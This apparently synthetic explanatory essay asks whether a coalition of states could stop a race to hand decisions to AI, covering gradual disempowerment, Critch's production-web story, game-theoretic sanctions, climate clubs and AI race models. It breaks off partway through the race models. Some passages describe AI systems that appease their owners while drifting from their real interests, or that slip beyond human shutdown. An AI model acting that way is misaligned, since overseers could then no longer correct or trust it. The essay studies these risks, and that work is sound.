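# Could an international coalition stop a race to hand control to AI?

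## The argument that other states could stop a race to hand over control

People hand over control to artificial intelligence (AI) when they keep giving AI systems decisions that people used to make, until they can no longer readily overrule the systems or take the decisions back. A company might start by letting software pick its suppliers and end with software doing the chief executive's work. A government might hand over tax audits, then the drafting of regulations, then the command of drones. This can happen even if nobody wants the final result, because each company or state would lose wealth, power or security by refusing a practice that its rivals have adopted. This competitive pressure can lead to a race to the bottom, in which every actor drops a safeguard because the others have dropped it, and all of them end up worse off.

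One proposal is for states that prefer to keep people in charge to form a coalition and penalize any state that hands too much control to AI. They could cut off trade, withhold technology or, in the extreme case, use military force. If the penalties outweighed the gains from going first, no state would have a reason to go first. This would require enough states with enough leverage and a shared dislike of the outcome, but not a world government. Some researchers, including Tom Davidson, expect states to find this kind of coordination easy. Others doubt it, and some people would not want to prevent a handover at all because they think it might turn out well.

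### How competition could produce a handover that few people want

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control to AI slowly. This would not require deception, a plan by any machine or a single leap in capability. Most earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI concerned either deliberate misuse or a sudden takeover, in which a system deceives its makers and then acts against them.

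Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies and states serve human interests fairly well today, in large part because they cannot run without humans. Pay for labour accounts for around 60% of US GDP and consumer spending for around 70%, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, all of whom can withhold their cooperation. Elections matter too, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the state's dependence on its citizens matters more. Without that dependence, a government comes to resemble a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and can neglect its population.

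Companies would hand control to AI to cut costs and work faster. AI systems work without rest, and an owner can copy them for the price of the computing. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would lose ground to those that do not, and might go out of business. States would hand over control because they compete with other states. A country that relied on people for defence, economic development or regulation could fall behind one that gave AI systems more power, and early movers stand to gain in military affairs, economic planning and diplomacy. Rulers also have a domestic motive, because software, as long as they control it, does not build its own power base, take bribes or refuse an order on grounds of conscience.

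A country could legislate against this, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions or restricting what AI systems may own. But the more value such rules sacrifice, the more companies gain by evading them. The rules also work badly if only some countries adopt them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could then end up in the states whose people have the least power. They therefore regard such limits as stopgaps that depend on international coordination, and add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

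That warning is a problem for the coalition proposal because the states that abstain from a handover are the ones that would have to punish it, and if the argument is right, they shrink relative to the offender every year they wait. Their own politics may also change, since companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying, and a government that draws its revenue from AI has less need to listen to citizens who object. A coalition would therefore do best to act early, but that is when it would have the least evidence that anything was wrong.

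*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives and supports the argument with historical analogy. It doesn't estimate how much more a state gains by ceding control to AI than by using the same AI under human supervision, which is the quantity that matters most for deterrence. Modest penalties would cancel a small extra gain, but a coalition would need to inflict something close to ruin to cancel a large one.

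### Building a dangerous system and handing over control are different offences

The race to hand over control is different from the development race, the competition to build the most capable AI first, though the two are easy to confuse. In the development race, the fear is that a company or state in a hurry will train a system it cannot control. A handover concerns what people do with systems that already exist and that may behave exactly as their operators ask. Kulveit and colleagues stress that a society can drift away from what its members want while every individual AI system follows its instructions.

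A state could commit either offence without the other. It could train a reckless system without connecting it to anything. Another state could comply fully with an international ban on training while handing control of its ministries to models it bought the year before.

A coalition built to stop the development race would probably monitor compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. Frontier training needs a great deal of compute, only a few organisations can afford it, and each training run has a start date and a size. A handover of control has none of these features. It happens gradually, through sensible-looking changes to procurement contracts, office routines and chains of command in thousands of organisations, and there may never be a day on which an inspector could say that it had happened.

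States also have less reason to object when a neighbour automates its civil service than when it builds an uncontrollable AI system. An uncontrollable system could harm everyone, while an automated civil service first harms the neighbour's own citizens. Other states feel the effects only later and indirectly, as competitive pressure, and by then the natural response is to automate too.

In one respect, though, a handover is easier to punish than a development race. The gains from a handover probably build up over years, which gives the coalition time to respond. The winner of a development race might gain a decisive lead, an advantage so large that rivals can no longer punish whoever holds it, which would leave the coalition at most one chance to act. Stopping the development race would also help somewhat with the handover, since states would have reason to hand fewer decisions to weaker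 AI systems. It would not rule out a handover, because states could still use the systems they had already built.

### Three conditions that could prevent a future nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi considers the general form of the problem. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The definition depends on whether the dominant actors could have decided otherwise before the competition ran its course, not on whether the resulting future would be bad.

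His historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers get more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers do, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when the two fought over land. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, even though early farmers were less well nourished and sicker than the hunter-gatherers they displaced. No one chose this outcome for humanity, and no one could have done so with Stone Age technology.

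Assadi presents this only as a plausible reading of the archaeological and genetic evidence. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he conceded that no early farmer left a memoir calling farming a regrettable necessity. The example shows what competition can do where no coalition exists, but it cannot show how a coalition would have fared, because the foragers had no means of forming one.

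Assadi then names three conditions, any one of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future.

A world government could stop the race by banning practices that bring a competitive advantage and enforcing the ban with a monopoly on force. Assadi finds the long-run trend ambiguous, because political units have grown steadily larger but no state has ever ruled the world. He is also wary of a world government because it could become a tyranny, with no outside rivals to expose its failures or draw away its subjects.

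Strong multilateral coordination, such as an international coalition, could stop the race without any ruler. Assadi borrows an example from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were at risk of overfishing. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered sites, drew lots for starting places and moved along by one site each day. The fishers did all the monitoring and enforcement themselves, which was not hard because anyone who cheated was fishing at somebody else's site. Assadi suggests in a footnote that it may be more promising to promote this kind of coordination than world government.

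A strong defensive advantage could make coordination unnecessary, because a state that no one can conquer can ignore what its competitors are doing. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans kept their way of life for as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them. Nuclear weapons give some states similar protection today. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but far more than a twentieth of its political influence. Such protection would let a state refuse to hand over control without fearing for its survival, but it would also give an offender less to fear from the coalition.

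From the three conditions Assadi derives a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the other two)

It is a lower bound because a world government or a coalition might exist and still fail to use its power. Assadi supplies no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrations. Suppose someone thinks there is a 95% chance that no world government will arise, a 50% chance that strong coordination will then be missing as well, and an 80% chance that, failing both, there will be no strong defensive advantage. The product is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.38, so this person should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 38% or more. Now let the same person become an optimist about coordination and lower the middle figure to 10%. The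 bound falls to 7.6%. To bring it under 5% by way of the middle figure alone, they would have to be more than 93% sure that strong coordination will come about. (Assadi notes that anyone who expects human extinction or a takeover by uncontrolled AI to come first should scale the result down. With a 10% chance of either, 38% becomes about 34%.)

So anyone who dismisses the danger has to be very confident in one of the three conditions, and for most people that will be coordination. But the arithmetic assumes that competition decides the outcome whenever all three conditions fail, and Assadi himself gives reasons to doubt this. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and more of it would make them more competitive, and nobody has conquered them for it. He replies that the present slack may be temporary. People now live far above subsistence,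 and technology changes too fast for selection to run its course at any one level of technology, but both of these could end. That is a fair reply about the very long run, but it is weaker for the next few decades, when rich states might be rich enough to keep people in charge.

### Would actors with obedient machines fail to strike a bargain?

In 2021, two AI researchers, Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano, discussed how much slack there is and whether anyone would use it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several versions of a story about what Critch called the production web. In it, companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that hold back fall behind. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, until together they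 can operate without outside input. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or appeasing them. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, water and air that humans need but machines don't.

In one version, regulators demand detailed reports from the automated companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either loosen theirs too or become insignificant. When people finally ask for a shutdown, governments find that they could achieve it only through civil war.

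Critch draws attention to processes that continue no matter which actors perform the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler soon catches up. Persuading the whole group not to go can be easier than detaching one member. A coalition may therefore find a general agreement more feasible than it looks, but punishing one company or country will achieve little unless it changes what all the others expect.

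Christiano replied under the post that he did not see how the story could happen if the machines were aligned, meaning that they did what their owners wanted. An aligned company would automate just as fast and trade just as hard as an unaligned one, but would pay the proceeds to its shareholders. He asked why an aligned automated chief executive would not warn the board if the whole economy were heading for disaster. The machines would have every reason to help people reach an agreement, and he thought the treaties they would try to arrange deserved more attention than the differences between Critch's stories.

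Critch answered that he meant the story to show a failure of bargaining. In it, a company's board finds that regular meetings with its automated chief executive slow the company down, so it tells the system to stop holding them. Each board wishes the others would not do this, but the boards fail to agree to stop, and antitrust law might even prevent such an agreement. Christiano was not persuaded. He considered a system that keeps its owner content from day to day, while drifting further from what the owner really wants, a textbook case of misalignment.

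This dispute rested on a disagreement about how large an advantage a group gains by neglecting human interests. Christiano thought that looking after those interests takes very few resources, so groups that do it lose ground very slowly. He estimated that if the average saver saves 99% of income and you save 95%, your share of the world falls by about half in the time the economy takes to grow 10,000-fold. (If wealth simply grows in proportion to saving, the fall is nearer a third, which helps his case.) Critch thought the early advantage could be larger. He imagined two societies that both mean to preserve human values. A faction that cares only for efficiency arises in one of them, but too subtly to prompt the two societies' leaders to meet and regulate it. Its society pulls ahead. By the time the other society feels threatened, the first one's leaders can no longer control the faction,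 and the second society develops a similar faction of its own. Christiano kept asking why the efficient faction should win, and he did not get an answer that satisfied him.

A third participant, Carl Shulman, in effect made the case for a coalition. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together accounted for roughly two fifths of the world economy and a larger share of AI and computing. He argued that these powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction, and have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers told them honestly where things were heading, they could reach a bargain because there were few of them, and they were rich enough to sacrifice a lot for safety while staying ahead of everyone else. He allowed that this could change if AI let small firms or countries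 match the great powers before those powers could prevent it. Critch responded by putting at least a 10% chance on two or more societies giving up control step by step within the century until humans died out, and at most about 3% on a takeover by a single power.

Those figures are one person's judgement, and the exchange ended without agreement. Christiano still took the risk of failure seriously. Soon afterwards he published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), about what might happen if alignment proves hard, and remarked that it was similar in many ways to Critch's story.

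Christiano and Shulman seem right that honest machines would remove one common cause of failed bargains, which is that the parties hold different information. The machines would not obviously solve the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party cannot bind its future self. Assadi, following the political scientist James Fearon, describes two states that agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They could divide the disputed resources accordingly and avoid fighting. But once the first state has its 60% it is stronger, and nothing stops it from making new demands. Excellent forecasts do not prevent this. Assadi mentions possible remedies, such as having each party to a treaty deposit a large sum that it forfeits if it cheats, but states have not yet tried them on anything this important.

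Shulman's argument also depends on what the advisers would warn leaders about. Leaders may well unite to prevent their own imminent deaths. The milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, a prosperous country whose citizens have lost their say, threatens leaders much less, and some would like it.

### What a coalition would have to do

To stop a race to hand over control, a coalition would have to manage five things.

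1. Agree on the offence. Every government uses software to make some decisions, so the members need a line between that and a handover. Critch's board crossed it, arguably, on the day it told its system to stop checking in, and from outside that would have looked like a minor change to the calendar.

2. See it. Verification, the means by which parties check that the others are complying, cost the fishers of Alanya almost nothing, because a cheat was in plain view of the person he was cheating. Nobody occupies that position when a foreign ministry stops reading the recommendations it approves.

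3. Be able to hurt the offender. The members must control something the offender needs and cannot soon replace, such as a large market or a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut others off. They must also act before the offender gains a decisive lead.

4. Be willing to pay for doing so. Sanctions cost the countries that impose them, and each member would prefer to let the others bear the cost while it enjoys the result. This is second-order free riding, and it can sink a coalition whose members all sincerely want the offender punished.

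5. Stay together. With no authority above them, the members need a self-enforcing agreement, one that each finds it worthwhile to keep unprompted. The competitive pressure that tempted the offender bears on them as well, and it grows if the offender prospers. A member that defects collects the gains of a handover, and it can also pick up the trade that the remaining members have given up.

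## Game theory: when a group of states will keep punishing

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has long examined when members of a group will punish a defector at a loss to themselves and what keeps the group together. Its models leave out almost everything about real governments, but they show which quantities decide whether a coalition holds, such as how much a defector gains and how much the others lose by punishing it.

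### Two states that meet every year

Suppose two states each decide every year whether to keep people in charge or hand control to AI. If both keep people in charge, each gets 3, in units of whatever governments care about. If both hand over control, each gets 1. If only one does, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever its rival does, a state does better this year by handing over control (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but if both do so, each gets 1 instead of 3.

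If the states play only once, both hand over control. If they expect to go on playing, each can make its choice next year depend on what the other does now. The simplest way is the "grim" strategy: hold back until the other side defects, then hand over control for good. Let δ be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff compared with the same payoff today. A state that keeps the agreement gets

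3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

and a state that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later year:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which works out to

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The top of the fraction is what the defector gains in the first year, and the bottom is how far its payoff falls once the punishment starts. The economist Scott Barrett gives the same formula for any number of countries in *The economics of international agreements* (1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). In his main example, on pollution, the threshold is also one half, however many countries take part. A government meets that threshold unless it discounts the future by more than 100% a year, so cooperation looks easy.

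Cooperation looks harder to sustain when the payoffs resemble those of a handover of control. If the lone defector gets 9 instead of 5, the threshold for δ rises to (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75. Slow detection also raises the threshold. With the original payoff of 5, if the other state needs k years to notice, the defector collects 5 in each of those years, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. With a three-year delay δ must be at least 0.79, and with a ten-year delay at least 0.93. A handover can go unnoticed in office routines, so a delay of several years is easy to imagine.

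Patience is also only part of δ. A ruler who expects to lose office next year gives little weight to what happens afterwards, and so does a state that expects to be beyond punishment by then. (Games in which the defector may win outright need a model of their own.)

### Why states call off punishments that hurt them

Barrett's FAO report discusses a flaw in the grim strategy. Once a state has defected, everyone would do better to forgive it and start again. In the example, both states get 1 a year while the punishment lasts and 3 a year if they drop it. If a state expects to be forgiven after a year, it can choose between getting 3, 3, 3 by cooperating and 5, 3, 3 by defecting, so it will defect however patient it is. A threat deters only if the states making it would still want to carry it out after a defection. Economists call an agreement that meets this test renegotiation-proof.

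The flaw is worse for a handover than for most offences, because the grim punishment is for every other state to hand over control too. The coalition exists to prevent that, and the states might not be able to reverse it.

A punishment that benefits the punisher avoids this problem. Suppose that after a defection the offender must hold back for a year while the other state takes the 5, and then both return to 3. The injured state prefers punishing to forgiving, since it gets 5 instead of 3. The offender gains 2 in the first year and loses 3 in the second, so the threat deters it if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 0.67. The offender must also prefer accepting the punishment to defying it, but that requires only δ ≥ 0.33. The states need more patience than under the grim strategy, but the offender has reason to believe the threat. Between real governments, the equivalent punishment might be a payment or a trade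 concession.

### Ten states, when eight are enough

With more than two states, somebody has to volunteer. Suppose a state has handed over control and ten others are considering sanctions. Joining costs each of them 2. If at least eight join, the sanctions work and all ten gain 3, including any that stayed out. If fewer than eight join, the sanctions fail and the states that joined have wasted their money. Each state's payoff depends on how many of the other nine join:

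| Others that join | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | −2 | 0 |
| exactly 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 or 9 | 1 | 3 |

A state gains by joining only in the middle row. It is stable for no state to join, because a state that joined alone would lose 2 and achieve nothing. It is also stable for exactly eight to join. Each of the eight gets 1 and would drop to 0 by leaving, since the sanctions would then fail, while each of the two outsiders gets 3 and would drop to 1 by joining. Nine or ten members is not stable, because any member could leave and get 3 instead of 1 while the others kept the sanctions working. One to seven members is not stable either, because each member loses 2 without making the sanctions work and would do better to leave.

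The ten states gain 14 in total when eight join and two free-ride, but only 10 when all ten join. However, there are 45 ways to choose the eight, and every state would prefer to be one of the two left out. If they can't settle the membership beforehand, a state should join only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that exactly seven others will. Suppose that each of the others joins independently with the same probability. The chance that exactly seven join is highest when that probability is 78%, and even then it is only 31%. So all ten governments could decline to join, even though they all want the sanctions to succeed and each would gain from being one of the eight.

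A treaty could help by taking effect only when the eighth state ratifies it. Then no state risks joining a sanction that fails, though each is still tempted to be one of the two that stay out. Requiring all ten to ratify would give each state a reason to sign, because the treaty would fail without it, but only if states believed the requirement would hold. If nine had ratified and the tenth refused, the nine would get 1 each by going ahead without it and 0 by giving up. The tenth state can therefore expect them to rewrite the treaty.

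The example assumes that a state loses the same amount by punishing however many others join in, which may be too pessimistic. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models punishers who act only as a group. Scientific American explains that the model requires a quorum and that each of n punishers has an expected loss of k/nᵃ, where k is the expected loss from punishing alone and a is greater than 1. If a is 2, four punishers each expect to lose a sixteenth of what one would lose alone. The reasoning is that an outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt the punishers. This fits retaliation fairly well, because a great power can bully one small country more easily than eight large ones. It fits lost trade less well, because an exporter that gives up a customer loses the sale however many other exporters do the same.

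### Punishing the states that do not punish

The coalition could also punish the two states that stay out, which would deal with second-order free riding. But each state could leave that punishment to others, and punishing the states that did so would raise the same problem again, without end. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that explaining cooperation by the threat of punishment leaves the punishment to be explained.

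The political scientist Robert Axelrod tried to stop the regress in a 1986 computer simulation, which Galán and Izquierdo rebuilt in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005). The model has 20 agents, each with a level of boldness (how readily it defects) and a level of vengefulness (how likely it is to punish a defection it sees). A defector gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. When an agent punishes a defector, the punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9. Strategies that score well spread to the next generation. Under these rules alone, vengeful agents lose points by punishing while the others benefit from the order they maintain, so vengefulness dies out and everyone defects.

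Axelrod then added a metanorm, a rule that agents must also punish anyone who sees a defection and fails to punish it. Each punishment again took 2 points from the punisher and 9 from the agent punished. He ran the simulation five times, for 100 generations each, and cooperation took hold every time. In diplomacy the nearest equivalent is the secondary sanction, which penalizes third parties for dealing with the target.

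Galán and Izquierdo ran the same model 1,000 times for a million generations, and in the long run the norm usually collapsed. When defections are rare, they tend to be ones that few agents see, so an agent that ignores one is unlikely to be caught. Agents then become less vengeful and bolder, and by the time defections are common again, too few agents are willing to punish them. Under Axelrod's penalties, an agent could gain at most 3 in a round by defecting but could lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. When Galán and Izquierdo cut the penalty for not punishing, and the punisher's own loss from imposing it, to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly. They considered the lower figures more realistic, since people who complain about a latecomer seldom complain about those who said nothing.

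The norm did better when defection was more tempting. When the reward for defecting was raised from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all runs, because frequent defections kept exposing the agents that failed to punish. That is discouraging for a coalition against handovers, which might face one well-hidden violation after years of quiet. Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms* (2009), generally supported Axelrod's results. But in that study metanorms failed when some groups had more power than others, as some states do, unless the agents had a more elaborate system of sanctions.

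In a different model, from *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd and colleagues, 2003), rare violations do help sustain punishment. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff all the time, but being ready to punish lowers it only when there is a defector to punish. If defectors are scarce, punishers do almost as well as free riders, and a small additional influence can keep them punishing. For states, that influence might be an alliance or a domestic law that makes sanctions automatic.

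A working system in which states punish those that fail to punish will enforce whatever rule the states have. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed this in their 1992 paper "Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups". The review *Punishment* (2019) also states that punishment can stabilize any behaviour within a group.

For example, suppose each state loses 4 by following a practice that benefits nobody. A state that abandons the practice loses 6 to penalties. A state loses 1 if it helps to impose those penalties, and 6 if it refuses. Each state then follows the practice because losing 4 is better than losing 6, and helps to punish because losing 1 is better than losing 6. No state can do better by changing its behavior alone. While every state complies, no state has to punish another, so the arrangement looks peaceful and might be mistaken for consent.

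The practice could equally be keeping people in charge or handing control to AI. For example, a bloc of automated economies could refuse to trade with countries whose ports and courts rely on human officials, on the grounds that people are slow and take bribes, and could also cut off anyone who trades with those countries. Such a bloc could be as stable as a coalition against handovers. So the model gives no reason to expect the better rule to win, and whichever rule the powerful states adopt first would have a large advantage.

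### Why self-enforcing agreements tend to be small or shallow

The models of norms assume that someone can impose a heavy penalty. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied agreements whose only sanction is that members relax their own efforts. He concluded that such agreements can do little when many countries share the problem.

Barrett's FAO report works through an example with ten identical countries that can cut pollution. Each country's net benefit is 10 times the total cut, minus 0.125 times the square of its own cut. Acting alone, each cuts 40 units and gets a net benefit of 3,800. If some sign a treaty, the signatories choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, and the others still cut 40 units each.

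| Signatories | Each signatory earns | Each outsider earns | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | n/a | 200,000 |

With two signatories, a third country can join without loss, because it earns 4,600 either way. A fourth country's payoff would fall from 6,200 to 5,600 if it joined, so it stays out. The treaty stops at three members and captures about 12% of the possible gain. Members stay because the others would cut less if one left, but that punishment is mild, and each departure matters less to the others as the number of countries grows.

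Other assumptions about costs and benefits allow more members, but mostly when there is little to gain. In the same report, Barrett also modelled rich countries that pay poorer ones to protect species, this time with repeated play and renegotiation-proof punishments. When conservation was very cheap relative to its value, as many as 71 countries could sustain full cooperation, but a group of twenty would have gained only 0.02 (in the model's units) because its members would have conserved nearly as much without an agreement. As he raised the cost in steps of ten, the maximum number of cooperating countries fell from 71 to 23, then 7, then 3, while the gain to a group of twenty rose to 1.7, then 124, then 1,823. Large gains go with small agreements because a wide gap between what suits one country and what suits them all makes cooperation valuable and cheating tempting.

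For AI, this means that if states would mostly keep people in charge anyway, a treaty with nearly 200 members is possible but would achieve little. If competitive pressure is strong, states need the treaty badly, but it is unlikely to hold by itself. A treaty may still work if only a few countries matter. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) found that the largest workable group depends on the problem. In some cases even three countries are too many, while in others 200 can cooperate. If Shulman is right that a handful of powers hold most of the AI and computing, they might reach a serious agreement among themselves, though they would still need a way to deal with everyone who buys the technology later.

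### A club that charges outsiders

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, accepted the result about small agreements and proposed a way round it. He distinguished internal penalties, in which players withdraw cooperation within the same game, from external ones, which draw on some other relationship. Threatening to pollute more because a neighbour pollutes is an internal penalty, and it hurts everyone. A tariff is external. He also noted that, on Barrett's reading of existing treaties, the few that get countries to do much more than they would have done anyway include external penalties. (The ozone treaty is the usual example.)

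Members of Nordhaus's club agree to a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested the idea with a model that divides the world into 15 regions and uses 2011 data on their output, emissions and trade. He modeled 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a tonne, with eleven tariff rates, from 0% to 10%. For each version, he searched for a membership that no region, alone or with others, would want to change, and he found one for all but six.

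With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $25 a tonne, a 3% tariff was enough to capture all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5% tariff captured nearly all of them. In one example, every high-income country except the United States has joined a club with a $25 carbon price. By joining, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year if there were no tariff, but gain $44.1 billion if the tariff were 4%.

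Nordhaus's tariff removes second-order free riding, in which members leave the punishing to others, because each member gains by imposing the tariff and has no reason to stop. A large importer that taxes foreign goods pushes down the price that foreign sellers receive, so a modest tariff makes the importing country richer. Nordhaus contrasts this with European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which would raise energy prices in Europe.

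The results for $100 a tonne are more worrying. Even a 10% tariff did not get every region to join. At middling tariffs, aiming for $100 produced a lower average carbon price than aiming for $50, because most regions preferred paying the tariff to joining, and the few members could tax only a small share of any outsider's trade. A more ambitious target can therefore leave a club too small to punish outsiders.

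The 4% tariff in the example above would do little to deter a state that expected faster growth from handing control to AI. The tariff changes the American position by $52.3 billion a year: $15.6 billion lost by staying out of the club and $36.7 billion forgone by not collecting the tariff from others. That was about a third of one percent of US output in 2011. If a state expected the handover to raise its growth by even half a percentage point a year, it would accept the tariff, because the extra growth would soon outweigh the loss. The club would then need much harsher measures, which would again cost the punishing states money, because raising a tariff enriches a country only up to a point and refusing to sell chips means losing the revenue from them.

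Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and he proposed changing international trade law to forbid it. A small country might obey such a ban, but the United States or China probably would not. He also ruled out side payments between members, because these can break up a coalition. If three regions split a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and any new division can be upset in the same way. Ruling out side payments could be a serious limitation for an AI coalition, which might need to compensate poorer members for what they give up.

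### Bluffs, broken promises and deposits

So far the offender has either complied or suffered. In reality it would negotiate, and punishment that hurts both sides should make a deal attractive. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why states may fight even when a deal would leave both better off. Suppose, as in his argument, that two states have a 60% and a 40% chance of winning a war, and that by fighting each would lose the equivalent of 10% of what is at stake. The stronger state should accept any share above 50%, and the weaker one should accept any deal that leaves the stronger with less than 70%. Both should therefore prefer any division between those limits to war. The same reasoning applies to a coalition and an offender facing a long embargo.

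Fearon thought two obstacles mattered most. One is private information. Each side knows its own strength and determination better than the other does, and each has a reason to exaggerate. An offender will insist that its automated factories can survive any embargo, and the coalition will insist that it can keep the embargo going for decades. Since either side can say this whether or not it is true, it may take months of sanctions to learn who was bluffing. Assadi suggests that advanced lie detection, if it is possible, might help. Honest AI advisers might help less than Christiano hoped, because an adviser can tell its own government the truth and still keep that government's secrets from everyone else.

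The other obstacle is the commitment problem. An offender might promise to automate its tax office and go no further. But if automation makes it stronger every year, the coalition can't be sure the promise will still hold in five years, and it may prefer a confrontation now. The offender also has reason to worry, because dismantling its systems would give up the strength that would protect it if the coalition then broke its word. The parties could ask an AI system to enforce the deal, but if no government could overrule that system, they would be handing control to AI.

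The deposits Assadi mentions are a less drastic remedy. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed them for climate treaties in 2012. Each country would pay a deposit when it ratified the treaty, get it back with interest if it met its targets, and lose some or all of it if it missed them.

In the two-state game, a deposit worth more than 2 deters a defector that cares nothing about the future, because defecting gains it only 2 in the first year. If δ is 0.3, well below the threshold, the total advantage of defecting is about 1.14, so a smaller deposit is enough. With a deposit, the punishers don't have to give up any trade, and no state has to volunteer to punish. If the other states share the forfeited money, they have a reason to insist on the forfeit, but also a reason to find a member guilty. Both guilt and innocence would be hard to prove when the offence is a handover.

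The deposits might have to be very large. Suppose a country with an output of $30 trillion expects a handover to bring in an extra 1% of that output each year for ten years before anyone can undo it. Ignoring interest, its deposit would have to be around $3 trillion, held where neither it nor its rivals could take it. A state that expected a decisive lead might accept losing even that. A government that already intends to hand over control can refuse to pay the deposit, so the coalition would still need a tariff or some other penalty to make it join.

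## Models of AI races: when breaking ranks pays

Threats deter a defector only if others will still be able to punish it later. A race to build powerful AI might produce a winner that nobody can punish. Researchers have modeled such races, and their models help explain when defection is advantageous. Nearly all of them concern the race to develop AI, so their results apply only partly to a handover of control.

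### The first model: teams that trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams competing to build the first true AI. (Carl Shulman later argued that a few great powers could strike a bargain.) Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then picks a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

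Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team sees a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters a lot and cutting corners gains little.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its AI is now riskier by ε if it does. The gain and the loss balance when

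s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Extra teams make everyone less careful, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to fear from its own recklessness.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable one wins and is only as careful as its lead allows. Suppose it leads the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ. The runner-up would rather lose if (1 − e)s, its payoff from losing, is at least s − Δ. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without being overtaken.

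With μ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here, though adding teams can lower it slightly if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field. Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised that knowledge of capabilities raises the risk too. This is a problem for a coalition because inspectors who check whether a state is complying may also learn, and reveal, who is ahead. However, the teams in this model can't make agreements, so knowledge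 can only do harm. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

### What later models changed

*To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019) replaces the single choice with a race of many steps. At each step, a team either pays for safety precautions or skips them and moves faster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a similar race between two teams. The teams share the market at each step in proportion to their speed, whoever finishes first takes a large prize, and the chance of a disaster rises each time the winner skips precautions.

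A simplified version shows how much the outcome depends on that chance. Suppose the prize is worth 10, a team that skips precautions has a 30% chance of losing everything, and the small gains along the way don't matter. Two careful teams finish together and get 5 each. A team that skips precautions against a careful rival expects 7, and the rival gets nothing. If both skip precautions, each expects 3.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both will skip them.

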